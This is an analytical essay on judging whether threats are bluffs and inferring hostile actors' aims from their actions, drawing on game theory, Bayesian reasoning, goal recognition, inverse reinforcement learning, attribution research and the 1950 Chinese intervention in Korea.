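# Inferring a hostile actor's motive from their actions, and judging whether a threat is a bluff

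## Threats, bluffs and motives

When someone threatens serious harm, the people threatened have to judge whether he would do it, usually with little evidence. A common method is to ask what he wants. If carrying out the threat would deprive him of that, observers tend to conclude that he is bluffing.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who has lost his job at a chemical plant writes to the owners that he can still get into the control system. He says he will release a tank of chlorine upwind of the town unless they pay him $5 million by Friday night. The plant manager reasons that the engineer won't do it, because he wants money and releasing the gas would get him life in prison instead.

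The manager may well be right. But he has run four questions together.

- Can the engineer do it? This is a question about *capability*, the practical ability to carry out the harm, whatever the intention. His old password may be dead. A screenshot of the control panel would go some way towards an answer, and it would tell the manager almost nothing about the other questions.
- What does he want? His *motive* is the end for which he acts, such as money, revenge or the release of prisoners. The letter mentions money, but a man who hates his former employer can ask for money too.
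- Has he decided to do it? His *intention* is what he has decided to do, and several different motives could explain the same intention.
- Would he do it if the owners refused? This is what the manager needs to know, and he can have good answers to the other three without having this one.

An *operator* is any person, group or automated system that, like the engineer, controls a means of harm. A *threat* is a statement or act conveying that harm will follow unless someone meets a demand. Reichberg and Syse's *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* gives a wordless example: a state moves troops to a border so that its adversary will expect an attack if earlier demands go unmet. The paper also distinguishes threats from warnings, using an example from Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time is warning her, but if he says he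 will do it on purpose, he is threatening her.

People sometimes make threats without stating a demand. The philosopher Schiller points out in *Is that a threat?* that "I'm going to" followed by something violent can be a threat with an obvious but unstated condition, or a plain announcement of a plan. The difference matters a good deal to the target, because complying can prevent the violence only if there is a condition to meet.

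A *bluff* is a threat that its maker would not or could not carry out if the target refused.

"Intention" has wider uses than the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. This section uses the first sense. The second is close to "motive", but motive is broader because, as Anscombe (1957) observed in *Intention*, some motives are backward-looking. A man who kills someone for killing his brother is motivated by revenge, even though he doesn't hope to bring about anything further. Such motives complicate the plant manager's reasoning.

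### When the threatener has not decided

The engineer may be neither bluffing nor set on carrying out his threat. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, distinguishes two readings of a sentence like "I will do it if they refuse". On the first, the speaker already has an intention, and the condition is part of its content. On the second, he is only predicting that a refusal would lead him to form an intention he does not yet have. The engineer may also have written the letter in a rage on Tuesday and not thought past Friday at all.

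Ferrero holds that a conditional intention takes full effect as soon as someone adopts it, so a person who has one is already under rational pressure to keep the means ready. An engineer who has decided to open the valve if the owners refuse therefore has a reason to test his login now, before Friday, while one who only expects that he would get angry enough to open it doesn't have that reason yet.

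Ferrero's analysis also shows that a threatener's evident wish for payment is not a sign of bluffing. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Masetto can consistently intend to beat Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, while much preferring that he never try. Likewise, the engineer can hope for the money and still sincerely intend to use the gas if it does not come.

If he is undecided, there may be no answer on the day the letter arrives to whether he is bluffing. Whether he can carry out the threat is already settled, and if the password no longer works, he is bluffing whatever he thinks. But if it works, what he would do depends on a decision he has not made, which might be affected by how the owners word their refusal or whether he has slept. Even if his character already determines what he would do, nobody can tell what that is, including him. People sometimes carry out threats they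 never meant, or fail to carry out ones they did. As Schiller notes, a speaker who has made a threat still has to decide whether to act once the other party defies it.

States can deliberately leave open whether they would act on a threat at all. Reichberg and Syse discuss this posture, which is familiar from nuclear deterrence, as "studied ambiguity". They place it between a bluff and a firm conditional intention. It worries them because a government has to make real preparations to be believable, and a later miscalculation could lead to their use.

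So an observer is often estimating the chance of a future choice, where he may think he is uncovering a hidden fact.

### The argument from motive

The manager's reasoning is an instance of a general argument. The operator wants something. Carrying out the harm would defeat that aim. Therefore he will not carry it out, and the threat is empty. To get to the conclusion, the manager needs four premises:

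1. Observers know what the operator is after.
2. It is his only aim, or at least he has no other that the harm would serve.
3. He reasons well enough to see that the harm would defeat his aim, and he acts on what he sees.
4. He keeps control of events, so that the harm happens only if he chooses it at the time.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, the threat may still be empty, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

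In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a *non-credible threat* is one that a rational player would not carry out when the time came, because doing so would leave him worse off. Analysts find such threats by starting at the last decision in a game and working backwards. Econlib, an online economics library, describes an example from the economist Reinhard Selten in which a firm threatens a price war against any rival that enters its markets. The rival enters anyway, because it sees that a price war after its entry would only lose the firm money. Selten argued that the sensible prediction is the one in which every player's plan would still be worth following at each later point, a condition that game theorists call subgame perfection.

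He then applied the method to hostage-taking. Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, has a kidnapper demand a ransom *D*, the family offer an amount *C*, and the kidnapper either release or kill the hostage. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out the payoffs. Let *q* be the chance that the police catch him. He loses *X* if they catch him after a release, *Y* if he kills and stays free, and *Z* if he kills and they catch him, where *Z* is at least as large as *X*. The police return the ransom if they catch him. His expected payoffs are then

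release: (1 − *q*)*C* − *qX*

kill: −(1 − *q*)*Y* − *qZ*

The first minus the second is (1 − *q*)(*C* + *Y*) + *q*(*Z* − *X*), which is always positive, so killing the hostage leaves the kidnapper worse off even if the family offers nothing. Within the model, this proves the plant manager's argument.

Selten did not conclude that families can safely ignore kidnappers. If everyone were sure that the kidnapper would follow his interest, no family would pay, and kidnapping for ransom would make no sense. So he added a chance that the kidnapper kills anyway, against his own interest, because the offer falls short. That chance is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*): zero if the family pays in full, *a* if it pays nothing, and half of *a* if it pays half. The largest demand the family will then meet in full is

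*D* = [*a*/(1 + *a*)] × [*W*/(1 − *q*)]

where *W* is the family's loss from the hostage's death, expressed in money. Put in some made-up values, with *W* at $9 million and *q* at one quarter. If *a* is 0.2, the kidnapper can extract $2 million. If *a* is 0.01, he can extract about $119,000, and if *a* is zero, nothing. The entire ransom is a payment against the possibility that he will do something that does not pay.

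The proof also depends on Selten's assumption that the kidnapper runs the same risk of capture whether he kills or releases the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues let the two risks differ. Release remains his best choice if capture is more likely after a killing, but killing can become the rational option if capture is more likely after a release, as it might be when the hostage has seen his face. The kidnapper's wish for money is unchanged in this version, but an observer who considered only that motive would overlook his wish to stay out of prison.

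### Where the premises give way

Working backwards through a game shows what a person with certain payoffs would do if he acted on them, but not whether the operator has those payoffs. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither the behaviour of states nor their domestic characteristics are a reliable basis for judging their intentions. That is a strong position, and it concerns governments, in which many people act for many reasons. Yet even a lone extortionist's demand is weaker evidence of his aim than it seems. Reichberg and Syse report the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that a person can make a threat while secretly hoping the target will resist, because refusal gives him a pretext for what he already wanted to do.

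Mixed motives are probably more common than fake ones. Suppose the engineer wants the money and also resents the company. While payment is possible, both motives give him reason to wait, because releasing the gas would lose him the money and he could take revenge later. Once the owners refuse for good, only the resentment motivates him. The plant manager should have asked what the engineer would still want on Friday night, instead of what he wanted on the day of the letter.

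Someone with no malice may also carry out a threat at a loss if he expects to make more threats and wants the next target to believe him. The economist Schelling notes in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person can break one large threat into a series of small ones and carry out the first few to show that he will carry out the rest.

Schelling's essay mostly considers the problem from the threatener's side. In the kind of threat that interests him, the threatener has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after it, and the target can see this. The threatener therefore has to change his own incentives or appear to. He can bluff about his costs, pretend to be mistaken about them so that the target fears he will blunder ahead, or pretend to be vengeful, although Schelling remarks that this last option is probably most available to people who really are. This weakens the third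 premise for an observer, since an operator who is faking poor judgement and one who has it may look much alike.

He can also give up control deliberately, which removes the fourth premise. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), describes the extreme form, a system that retaliates automatically and that nobody can stop once it is triggered. Milder versions hand the decision to an agent who is less tempted to back down. The danger is that events then continue without anyone choosing them. Slantchev recounts that during the Cold War the United States kept many of its bombers in the air, and that in a crisis they set off for their targets automatically. A communications failure could have started a war after the crisis had ended. The Air Force therefore required the planes to wait at holding points and turn for home unless they received an explicit order to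 attack. The engineer might take no such precaution. If he has set a timer for midnight on Friday and the police arrest him on Thursday, the timer will keep running whatever his motives are.

The more confidently targets rely on the argument from motive, the more reason a determined operator has to make one of its premises false.

### What evidence does to a probability

Since the argument rarely delivers certainty, an observer needs a way to combine it with whatever else he learns. Bayes' rule is the standard one. It takes the *prior*, the probability given to a hypothesis before considering the new evidence, and turns it into a *posterior*, the probability afterwards. Call a threat "real" if the operator would carry it out when the target refuses. (For an undecided operator, this includes the chance that he will decide to.) Then

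P(real, given the evidence) = P(evidence, if real) × P(real) ÷ P(evidence)

where the last term counts every way the evidence could arise, from real threats and bluffs alike.

Suppose the prior is 0.1, and that observers see preparations, such as someone testing a login, in 60% of real cases and 10% of bluffs. In a thousand such threats the numbers come out like this:

| | Preparations seen | None seen | Total |
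|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Bluff | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 cases with preparations, 60 are real, so the posterior probability that the threat is real is 0.4. That is four times the prior, but the threat is still more likely a bluff. If observers see no preparations, the probability falls to 40 in 850, a little under 0.05.

The strength of the evidence is measured by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. Now suppose that bluffers learn what observers look for and make the same preparations as often as those whose threats are real. Then 540 of the 900 bluffers show them too, and only 60 of the 600 cases with preparations are real. The probability stays at 0.1, so the preparations are worthless as evidence. This is why there is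 interest in *costly signals*, acts that a bluffer would find too expensive or risky to copy. They come up again with China's warning over Korea in 1950.

The prior can come from the *base rate*, the share of comparable past threats that were carried out, if anyone has counted them and they are really comparable. It can also come from the argument from motive, which can mislead. A manager who finds that argument convincing might start at 0.001 instead of 0.1. The same preparations, with the same likelihood ratio of 6, then raise his estimate only to about 0.006, and he does nothing. A mistake about motive therefore also reduces the effect of everything he learns afterwards, and if he starts at zero, no evidence can change his estimate.

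Someone judging a threat can make two kinds of error. A *missed attack* is dismissing a real danger, and a *false alarm* is acting on a danger that is not real. With the figures in the table, acting only when preparations appear produces 40 missed attacks and 90 false alarms per thousand threats. Acting on every threat produces no missed attacks but 900 false alarms, while ignoring every threat produces 100 missed attacks and no false alarms.

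Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but with the same evidence, reducing one increases the other. Slantchev notes that a missile warning system sensitive enough to detect a scattered strike will sometimes react to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack depends on how much harm each does, which "Deciding when a mistake would be catastrophic" discusses. For the plant manager, a false alarm means that the town spends one cold night in school gymnasiums because of a man whose password no longer works.

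## Working back from actions to aims

The plant manager had only a letter to judge from. Observers who can watch what someone does have more to go on, because people tend to take steps that lead to what they want without going far out of their way. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) formalizes this reasoning. Someone making a plan starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it with little effort. In *inverse planning*, an observer reverses this process, starting with the actions and working out how efficiently they would serve each goal the person might have.

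Suppose a thief drives off in a lorry full of gas cylinders, and the police follow it on traffic cameras. They can think of two places he might be going: a yard that buys stolen goods, and a square that is crowded on market days. For each destination they work out the cheapest route, and then how much more the route he has actually taken would cost him. A common rule for turning this into a probability is

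P(route, given the goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra cost)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and β measures how reliably the driver plans. If β is zero, he is as likely to take a long detour as the shortest road. The higher β is, the less likely the detours become.

For the first ten minutes he stays on the ring road, which is the best way to both places, so the police learn nothing about where he is going. Then he takes an exit that lies on the best route to the yard. For a man heading to the square, that exit would add 3 units of driving time, where a unit is, say, five minutes. If the constant of proportionality is about the same for both goals, the turn is exp(3β) times as probable for a man going to the yard as for one going to the square. This likelihood ratio is about 20 at β = 1 and about 1.8 at β = 0.2.

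Suppose the police initially thought there was a 10% chance that the lorry was heading for the square. After they see it take the exit, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 0.6% if they assume β is 1 for the driver, and to just under 6% if they assume it is 0.2. Because of that assumption alone, they might leave the market open at the lower figure or clear it at the higher one.

They have also assumed they know what he wants to avoid. A man taking gas cylinders to a crowded square might gladly drive fifteen minutes out of his way to avoid a bridge with a police post on it, so the detour would be no extra burden to him. He may also have taken the longer route because he doesn't know the town.

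### Goal recognition

Computer scientists have automated this kind of inference under the names plan recognition and goal recognition. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner 2016, written in 2009) describes it as planning in reverse. In Ramírez and Geffner's early version, which used a strict test, the computer keeps a goal on the list only if at least one optimal plan for reaching it contains the observed actions. In their example, someone starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. An observer sees him move from A to B and later from F to G. No shortest path to C includes both moves, so the computer drops C. Some shortest paths to I and to K include both, so the computer keeps those two goals and cannot tell from the observations which is right.

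The strict test works only for a perfect planner. In Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), an agent wanders across an 11 by 11 grid and eventually reaches one of six goals. Its path is not a shortest path to any of them, so the strict test would reject all six, including the right one. The revised method ranks the goals instead. For each goal, it measures how much longer the shortest path that includes the observed moves is than the shortest path that does not, and sets the odds of seeing those moves at exp(−β × the difference). After six steps, the difference is about 3.2 for goal A and about 0.8 for goal C. With β at 1, the observed moves have odds of about 1 to 24 if the agent wants A and 1 to 2.3 if it wants C.

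This comparison also favours a goal that required the agent's action over one that only allowed it. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and three goals lie ahead of it, one straight ahead and two off to the sides. A first step forward is consistent with an efficient path to any of them. But the goal straight ahead requires that step, while an agent going to either side could just as well have started sideways, so the step favours the goal straight ahead. For the police, a turn that the driver had to make to reach the yard would be better evidence that he was going there than a turn that was only one of several equally direct options.

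Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, a hidden planner rearranged lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the computer had seen 10% of the planner's actions, an average of 6 words tied as the most likely. The average fell to about 2.2 after half the actions and 1.1 after all of them. When the computer used an optimal planner, the true word was always among those tied for most likely, but it had been on the list of 20 from the start. If police have listed only the yard and the square, this method will never show them that the thief is taking the lorry to his brother's farm. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies the same assumption, that goals can be listed in advance, in attempts to detect an AI system's goals from its behaviour and from its internal states.

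β is a crude description of how people fall short, too. It treats every mistake as random noise, whereas people often fail because they look only a few steps ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. Their program could infer goals accurately even from attempts that failed or had to turn back, and it did better than standard methods that lacked such a model. A botched attack can therefore be good evidence of what the attacker was trying to do, provided the observer has the right idea of how he botched it.

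### How people judge where someone is going

Baker and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason this way. They showed 99 short animations to 16 participants at MIT. In each, a dot moved through a simple maze containing three lettered goals. Participants were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the alien had one fixed goal, and at 0.97 with a model in which it could change goals on the way, where 1 would be a perfect match.

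In some mazes, the alien could go through a gap in a wall or walk around it. When it walked around, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. If the alien then turned towards B, participants immediately changed their answer to B. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely because of all the earlier steps. Someone assessing a threat makes the same mistake by letting weeks of patient bargaining outweigh what an operator does after a refusal.

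A much simpler rule, which assumes that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, did almost as well as the best model, correlating with the ratings at 0.96. In a second experiment, again with 16 participants, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the last-move rule 0.91. The two methods give the same answer on most paths, so the experiments are only modest evidence that people do anything like the full calculation. The experiments also tested only whether the models match people's judgments, not whether people are right about real thieves.

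The β that best fitted the changing-goal model fell from 2.0 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, although the paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have been harder, and that its instructions may have mattered because they told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". By the rule above, a detour costing 3 counts against a goal by about 400 to 1 at β = 2 and by about 4.5 to 1 at β = 0.5. If one sentence in the instructions caused even part of the drop in β, observers' confidence in someone's rationality is a weak basis for a conclusion.

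### Why the same actions fit many aims

The driver's behaviour on the ring road fits two aims because he has not yet had to choose between them. More observation would resolve this ambiguity, but other kinds remain however long anyone watches.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover a *reward function*, a numerical score of how much an agent values each outcome, from the agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the central difficulty as "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for someone who is indifferent to every outcome. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb gives a single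 answer, but it may not be the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the earlier assumption that the agent acts optimally, which makes the problem much worse. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns what he wants into what he does and contains all his skill, biases and stupidity. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Their first theorem is that any reward function can account for any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. The theorem holds even though they allow the observer to know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

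A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such a planner, even though it seems silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate both the planner and the reward function. They then reverse the reward function, so that the person values everything he previously disliked, and also reverse the planner, so that he pursues the opposite of what he values. His behaviour is exactly the same, and the program is hardly any longer. So we cannot use simplicity to tell a sensible man who wants money from a perfectly perverse one who wants to be rid of it. They also conjecture that silly explanations are often simpler than the true one, and argue that this is because a realistic account of human biases needs a lot of detail. The results in general depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

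Nobody thinks that the lorry thief is perfectly perverse. People judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, which no amount of observation could supply. They call these *normative assumptions*.

I find the milder cases more worrying.

Suppose the engineer demands the $5 million in cash, ignores a counter-offer, and sets his deadline for a time when the banks are shut. He may want the money and be bad at extortion, or he may want revenge and have deliberately made his demand hard to meet so that it would be refused. An observer who chooses between these explanations is mostly relying on a view of how competent the engineer is.

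Work from 2025 and 2026 describes these limits more precisely but does not remove them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if an observer knows how a person plans, the person's behaviour determines his reward function only up to a term that depends on the state he is in. The driver might get a little pleasure from joining the ring road and an equal displeasure from leaving it. Over the journey the two cancel out, so he drives exactly like a man who feels neither, and no statistical method can distinguish the two men by their journeys.

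Watching the same person in different circumstances can help an observer infer their aims. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show this for a class of planners whose choices are slightly random, provided the observer sees them pursue the same aims in sufficiently different environments or with different degrees of patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that sufficiently varied observations can support predictions in a new environment even if part of the reward function stays unknown. But no number of environments removes the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is. With a threat, the new environment is the situation after a refusal, and observers have usually never seen the person making the threat in that situation.

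The actor's beliefs are also unknown. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an observer who already knows a competent agent's goal can infer from its behaviour how it believes the world works. Without further assumptions, though, nobody can work out both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour. The driver who turns towards the yard may want to reach the square but have a bad map. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI systems, addresses the more modest question of which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the beliefs that are consistent with its behaviour so far. The plant manager could usefully ask the same about the engineer. If the engineer would leave the valve shut on every plausible account of his aims and beliefs, the manager doesn't need to know which account is right.

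A threat also involves a second party, whose choices affect what the observer sees. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an observer who watches two players follow one fixed pair of strategies. In some games, the observer cannot work out a player's exact payoffs and may not even find payoffs that closely predict that player's best responses. For example, if every family has paid a particular kidnapper, his record does not show what he would do to a hostage whose family refused.

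### Moving so as to mislead

The analysis so far assumes that the driver doesn't care who is watching. If he does care, he can choose his route partly to influence the police. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of deception by movement, both taken from earlier research. *Ambiguity* means hiding information about the true goal, as the driver would by staying on the ring road for as long as it is a sensible route to both destinations. *Exaggeration* means moving towards a decoy, as he would by setting off for the yard and then doubling back to the square.

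Both can delay him, and he has to weigh the delay against what he gains from the observer's mistake. At β = 1, a detour that adds 3 units to his journey shifts the odds twentyfold towards the wrong destination. At β = 0.2, the same detour shifts them very little. The police who are surest that he drives efficiently are therefore the easiest to fool, unless they also consider that an efficient driver might want to fool them. Shishika and colleagues note that much of the earlier research gave the observer a fixed method of inference and often no suspicion of deception.

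Their own model lets the observer choose his strategy, and the deception in it concerns capability. Two attackers try to reach a circle that a rotating turret defends from the centre. The turret's operator does not know whether the attackers are slow or fast, and he has to decide which way to turn first. In the example that opens the paper, the number of attackers who get through is:

| | Attackers are slow | Attackers are fast |
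|---|---|---|
| Turn clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| Turn anticlockwise | 1 | 1 |

Fast attackers can move at the speed slow ones would use, so the operator cannot learn their real speed by watching. From some starting positions, they can force him to guess. The table assumes that he commits to a choice at the start, but the paper shows that the dilemma can persist even when he can react as they move. Similarly, a hostile actor who has so far done only small things may be capable of no more, or may be holding back.

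### Reading aims from consequences

People often assume that an actor wanted what his act brought about, without calculating costs and routes. The psychologists Jones and Davis described this in 1965 as *correspondent inference*. In their theory, an observer looks at the effects of an act, supposes that the actor intended some of them, and then attributes a lasting disposition to him. The inference should be stronger if the actor chose freely, and if the act had effects that the alternatives would not have had.

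In practice, people make too little allowance for an actor's lack of choice. In 1967, Jones and Harris tested this by having American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate each writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70. When students believed the writers had chosen their side, they put the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. When they believed an instructor had assigned the side, the figures were about 44 and 23. About half the gap remained, although it should have nearly vanished.

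The political scientist Max Abrahms applied the theory to terrorism in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He argues that people whose civilians are attacked infer the attackers' aims from the damage. A group may bomb apartment blocks in support of a limited demand, such as withdrawing troops from one territory, but the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society. A government that believes this has no reason to make concessions, because it expects the attacks to continue whatever it gives up. The plant manager made the opposite error when he trusted the stated demand so completely that he thought the threat must be empty.

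Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. By his count, they achieved 3 of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. The groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed. Those figures fit his explanation but don't directly measure what anyone inferred. He tested that in an experiment on a national sample of American adults, and reported evidence in *The Credibility Paradox* (2013) that people use a mental shortcut, taking extreme means as a sign of extreme ends. This is useful evidence about public opinion, but governments have intelligence services and negotiators, and might draw different conclusions.

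His critics dispute both the failure rate and the reason for it. Robert Pape linked 6 of the 11 suicide attack campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2001 to significant concessions. Jakana Thomas found in 2014 that African governments were more likely to negotiate with rebel groups that used more terrorism, and made more concessions to them. Selection is also a problem, because weak groups, and groups with aims that no government would accept, may attack civilians because they have no other option. Such groups would mostly fail even if their targets understood them perfectly.

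Selection also gives the targets' inference some basis. If groups with unlimited aims kill civilians more often than groups with limited ones, a massacre is evidence of unlimited aims, though how strong is an open question. Observers probably overrate this evidence when they assume that the group knows what works. To someone who thinks that bombing civilians never wins concessions, a group that bombs them for a limited demand seems to be acting against its own interest, and a wish to destroy explains its behaviour better. But the group may want exactly what it says it wants, and have concluded from cases like Pape's that bombing works.

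### Whether states can know each other's intentions

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether governments can overcome these difficulties. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, and that even correctly read intentions can change quickly. He concludes that a great power has to prepare for what others could do. Rosato takes the same side.

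Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are more optimistic. Glaser holds that a state can reveal something of its motives through the forces it buys, at least where the weapons suited to defence differ from those suited to attack. Kydd argues that a state that only wants security can reassure others with a concession large enough that an aggressive state would not copy it, yet small enough that the state making it is still safe if the other side takes advantage. His main example is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return.

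The disagreement is partly about how sure a government must be before it acts. Mearsheimer is right that the cuts could not make anyone certain, but a government can act on a drop in probability from 30% to 5%. A harder objection to answer is that the cuts had another explanation. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and a state that cannot afford its army will shrink it whether or not its plans are peaceful. If an aggressive but bankrupt Soviet Union would have made the same cuts, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the West learned little about Soviet intentions. It did learn that it would face half a million fewer soldiers, which was useful whatever those intentions were.

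## China's warning over Korea, 1950

Gorbachev tried to show peaceful aims by cutting troops. A government that is ready to fight has to convince its opponent that it will. In 1950 China threatened to enter the Korean War, but the United States did not believe it.

North Korea invaded South Korea in June. On 15 September, United Nations forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon, and the North Korean army soon collapsed. The US government had planned to stop at the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Now it had to decide whether to go on and unify the country by force. North Korea's northern border with China ran mostly along the Yalu River. The Communists had ruled China for only a year.

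Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, first warned in public that China would not "stand idle" if imperialists invaded its neighbour, as the Hong Kong newspaper China Mail reported in *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950). On 3 October he gave India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, a more specific warning. Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, *women yao guan*, according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). The verb *guan* can mean anything from being concerned with a matter to taking control of it. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within twelve hours, while his government would need eighteen to do anything useful, and Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

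The threat was more explicit by the time it reached Washington. In *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, Webb (1950) told American missions that China would send troops to help defend North Korea if US forces crossed, but not if only South Koreans did. In the Chinese transcript, Zhou speaks of American troops crossing but does not specify what China would do. Either someone made the message more explicit while relaying it, or the published transcript leaves something out.

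### Why Washington discounted it

US forces crossed the 38th parallel on 7 October. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) lists what had persuaded the administration that the risk of Chinese intervention was small. China had not moved large numbers of troops south of the Yalu, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilized its economy. It had not intervened just after Inchon, when intervention would have made the most military sense. Zhou had used a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust, had made no direct statement to the United Nations, and seemed to have softened his demand by exempting South Korean troops.

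On 12 October, the CIA and the intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force gave the president an agreed estimate. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East* (1950) says there were "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a full scale, and that this was "not probable in 1950". The agencies accepted that China could intervene effectively but doubted that it had a motive to do so. They thought a war with the United States could ruin China's economy and even endanger the regime. China would suffer extremely heavy losses without Soviet air cover, and accepting major Soviet help would make it more dependent on Moscow. Covert aid to North Korea offered most of the benefits with less risk.

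The agencies also listed reasons for China to fight, such as prestige, keeping a Western-style democracy off its border, and protecting the power Manchuria drew from the Yalu. In the estimate, they did not state how much weight Mao Zedong gave to any of these. Their argument was the same as the plant manager's, but with a longer list of motives.

A later CIA review (1955) mainly blames a misjudgement of Chinese and Soviet strategy. Analysts believed that fear of a general war would be decisive in restraining both governments, so they discounted Zhou's threats and reports of troop movements. They assumed that China could not play a decisive part in Korea without setting off a world war. They knew that Chinese "volunteers" might fight, but expected only minor reinforcements for North Korean units. They did not consider that China might send whole armies, call them volunteers, and have its enemies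 tacitly accept the fiction.

China's inaction also misled the CIA. When China did not intervene after UN forces landed at Inchon or crossed the 38th parallel, the agency seems to have grown more confident that it never would. But a government that had decided to intervene would also take no visible action during the weeks it needed to prepare its army.

### The crossing

By 1 November, some 80,000 Chinese soldiers appear to have crossed the Yalu, according to the US Army history *Korean Service*. They marched over mountain roads and hid during the day with their animals and equipment. If a unit had to move in daylight and an aircraft appeared, every man had to stop where he was, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't.

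The CIA told President Truman on 1 November that there were 15,000 to 20,000 Chinese troops in North Korea, and that their main aim was probably to hold a limited zone south of the Yalu and protect its power stations. Later that month, MacArthur's command estimated that there were no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, against over 440,000 UN troops. There were actually more than 300,000 Chinese troops. On 24 November, MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to get his soldiers "home by Christmas". The CIA estimated the same day that the Chinese and North Koreans would fight holding operations while trying to get the UN out by intimidation and diplomacy.

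The Chinese attacked two days later. Within a month they had driven the UN forces back from the Yalu to positions south of the 38th parallel. The attempt to unify Korea had failed, and the war lasted until 1953.

### What a bluffer could not afford

The American reading was wrong, but it followed a respectable theory, which gives the price at which a costly signal puts off a bluffer.

Suppose a bluffer wants a prize worth *V*, and the target would yield with probability *p* after seeing the signal. If the target refuses, the bluffer backs down and gets nothing. Sending a signal that costs *c* then earns him *pV* − *c* on average, so he is better off keeping quiet when

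*c* > *pV*

If the prize is worth 10 and the target yields half the time, a signal deters bluffing only if a bluffer would have to give up more than 5 to send it. If the signal were so persuasive that the target yielded nine times in ten, the bluffer would have to give up more than 9, because a more persuasive signal is also more tempting to fake.

The signal must still be worth sending for a government that means what it says. A bluffing government that marches an army to a frontier and back might lose 6 units of payoff, because it has no other use for the army there. A government that will probably need the army there anyway might lose only 2. If China was resolved, it therefore had a way to prove it without losing too much. Since China did not do so, the theory implies that it was probably bluffing.

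The evidence was less clear than this account suggests. The CIA had reported on 8 September that about 400,000 Chinese troops were near the Korean border or moving towards it. On 4 October, the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee's *Report of Indications of Soviet-Communist Intentions* (1950) noted further deployments to Manchuria. These movements took resources, but China might have made them only because it was worried about its border, so they were weaker evidence than an army openly taking up positions in Korea would have been.

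### When hiding strength pays

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling was puzzled that China had not entered Korea early and openly. He suggested that doing so might have persuaded the UN command to be content with the territory it held. China instead attacked by surprise, gaining a large tactical advantage but losing the chance to deter a further UN advance.

Slantchev answers that a visible signal also helps the enemy prepare. UN aircraft could have destroyed Chinese columns before they reached the front, and a forewarned United States might have put more effort into the war. China needed to look strong to the Americans while it might still stop them, but weak if war was coming.

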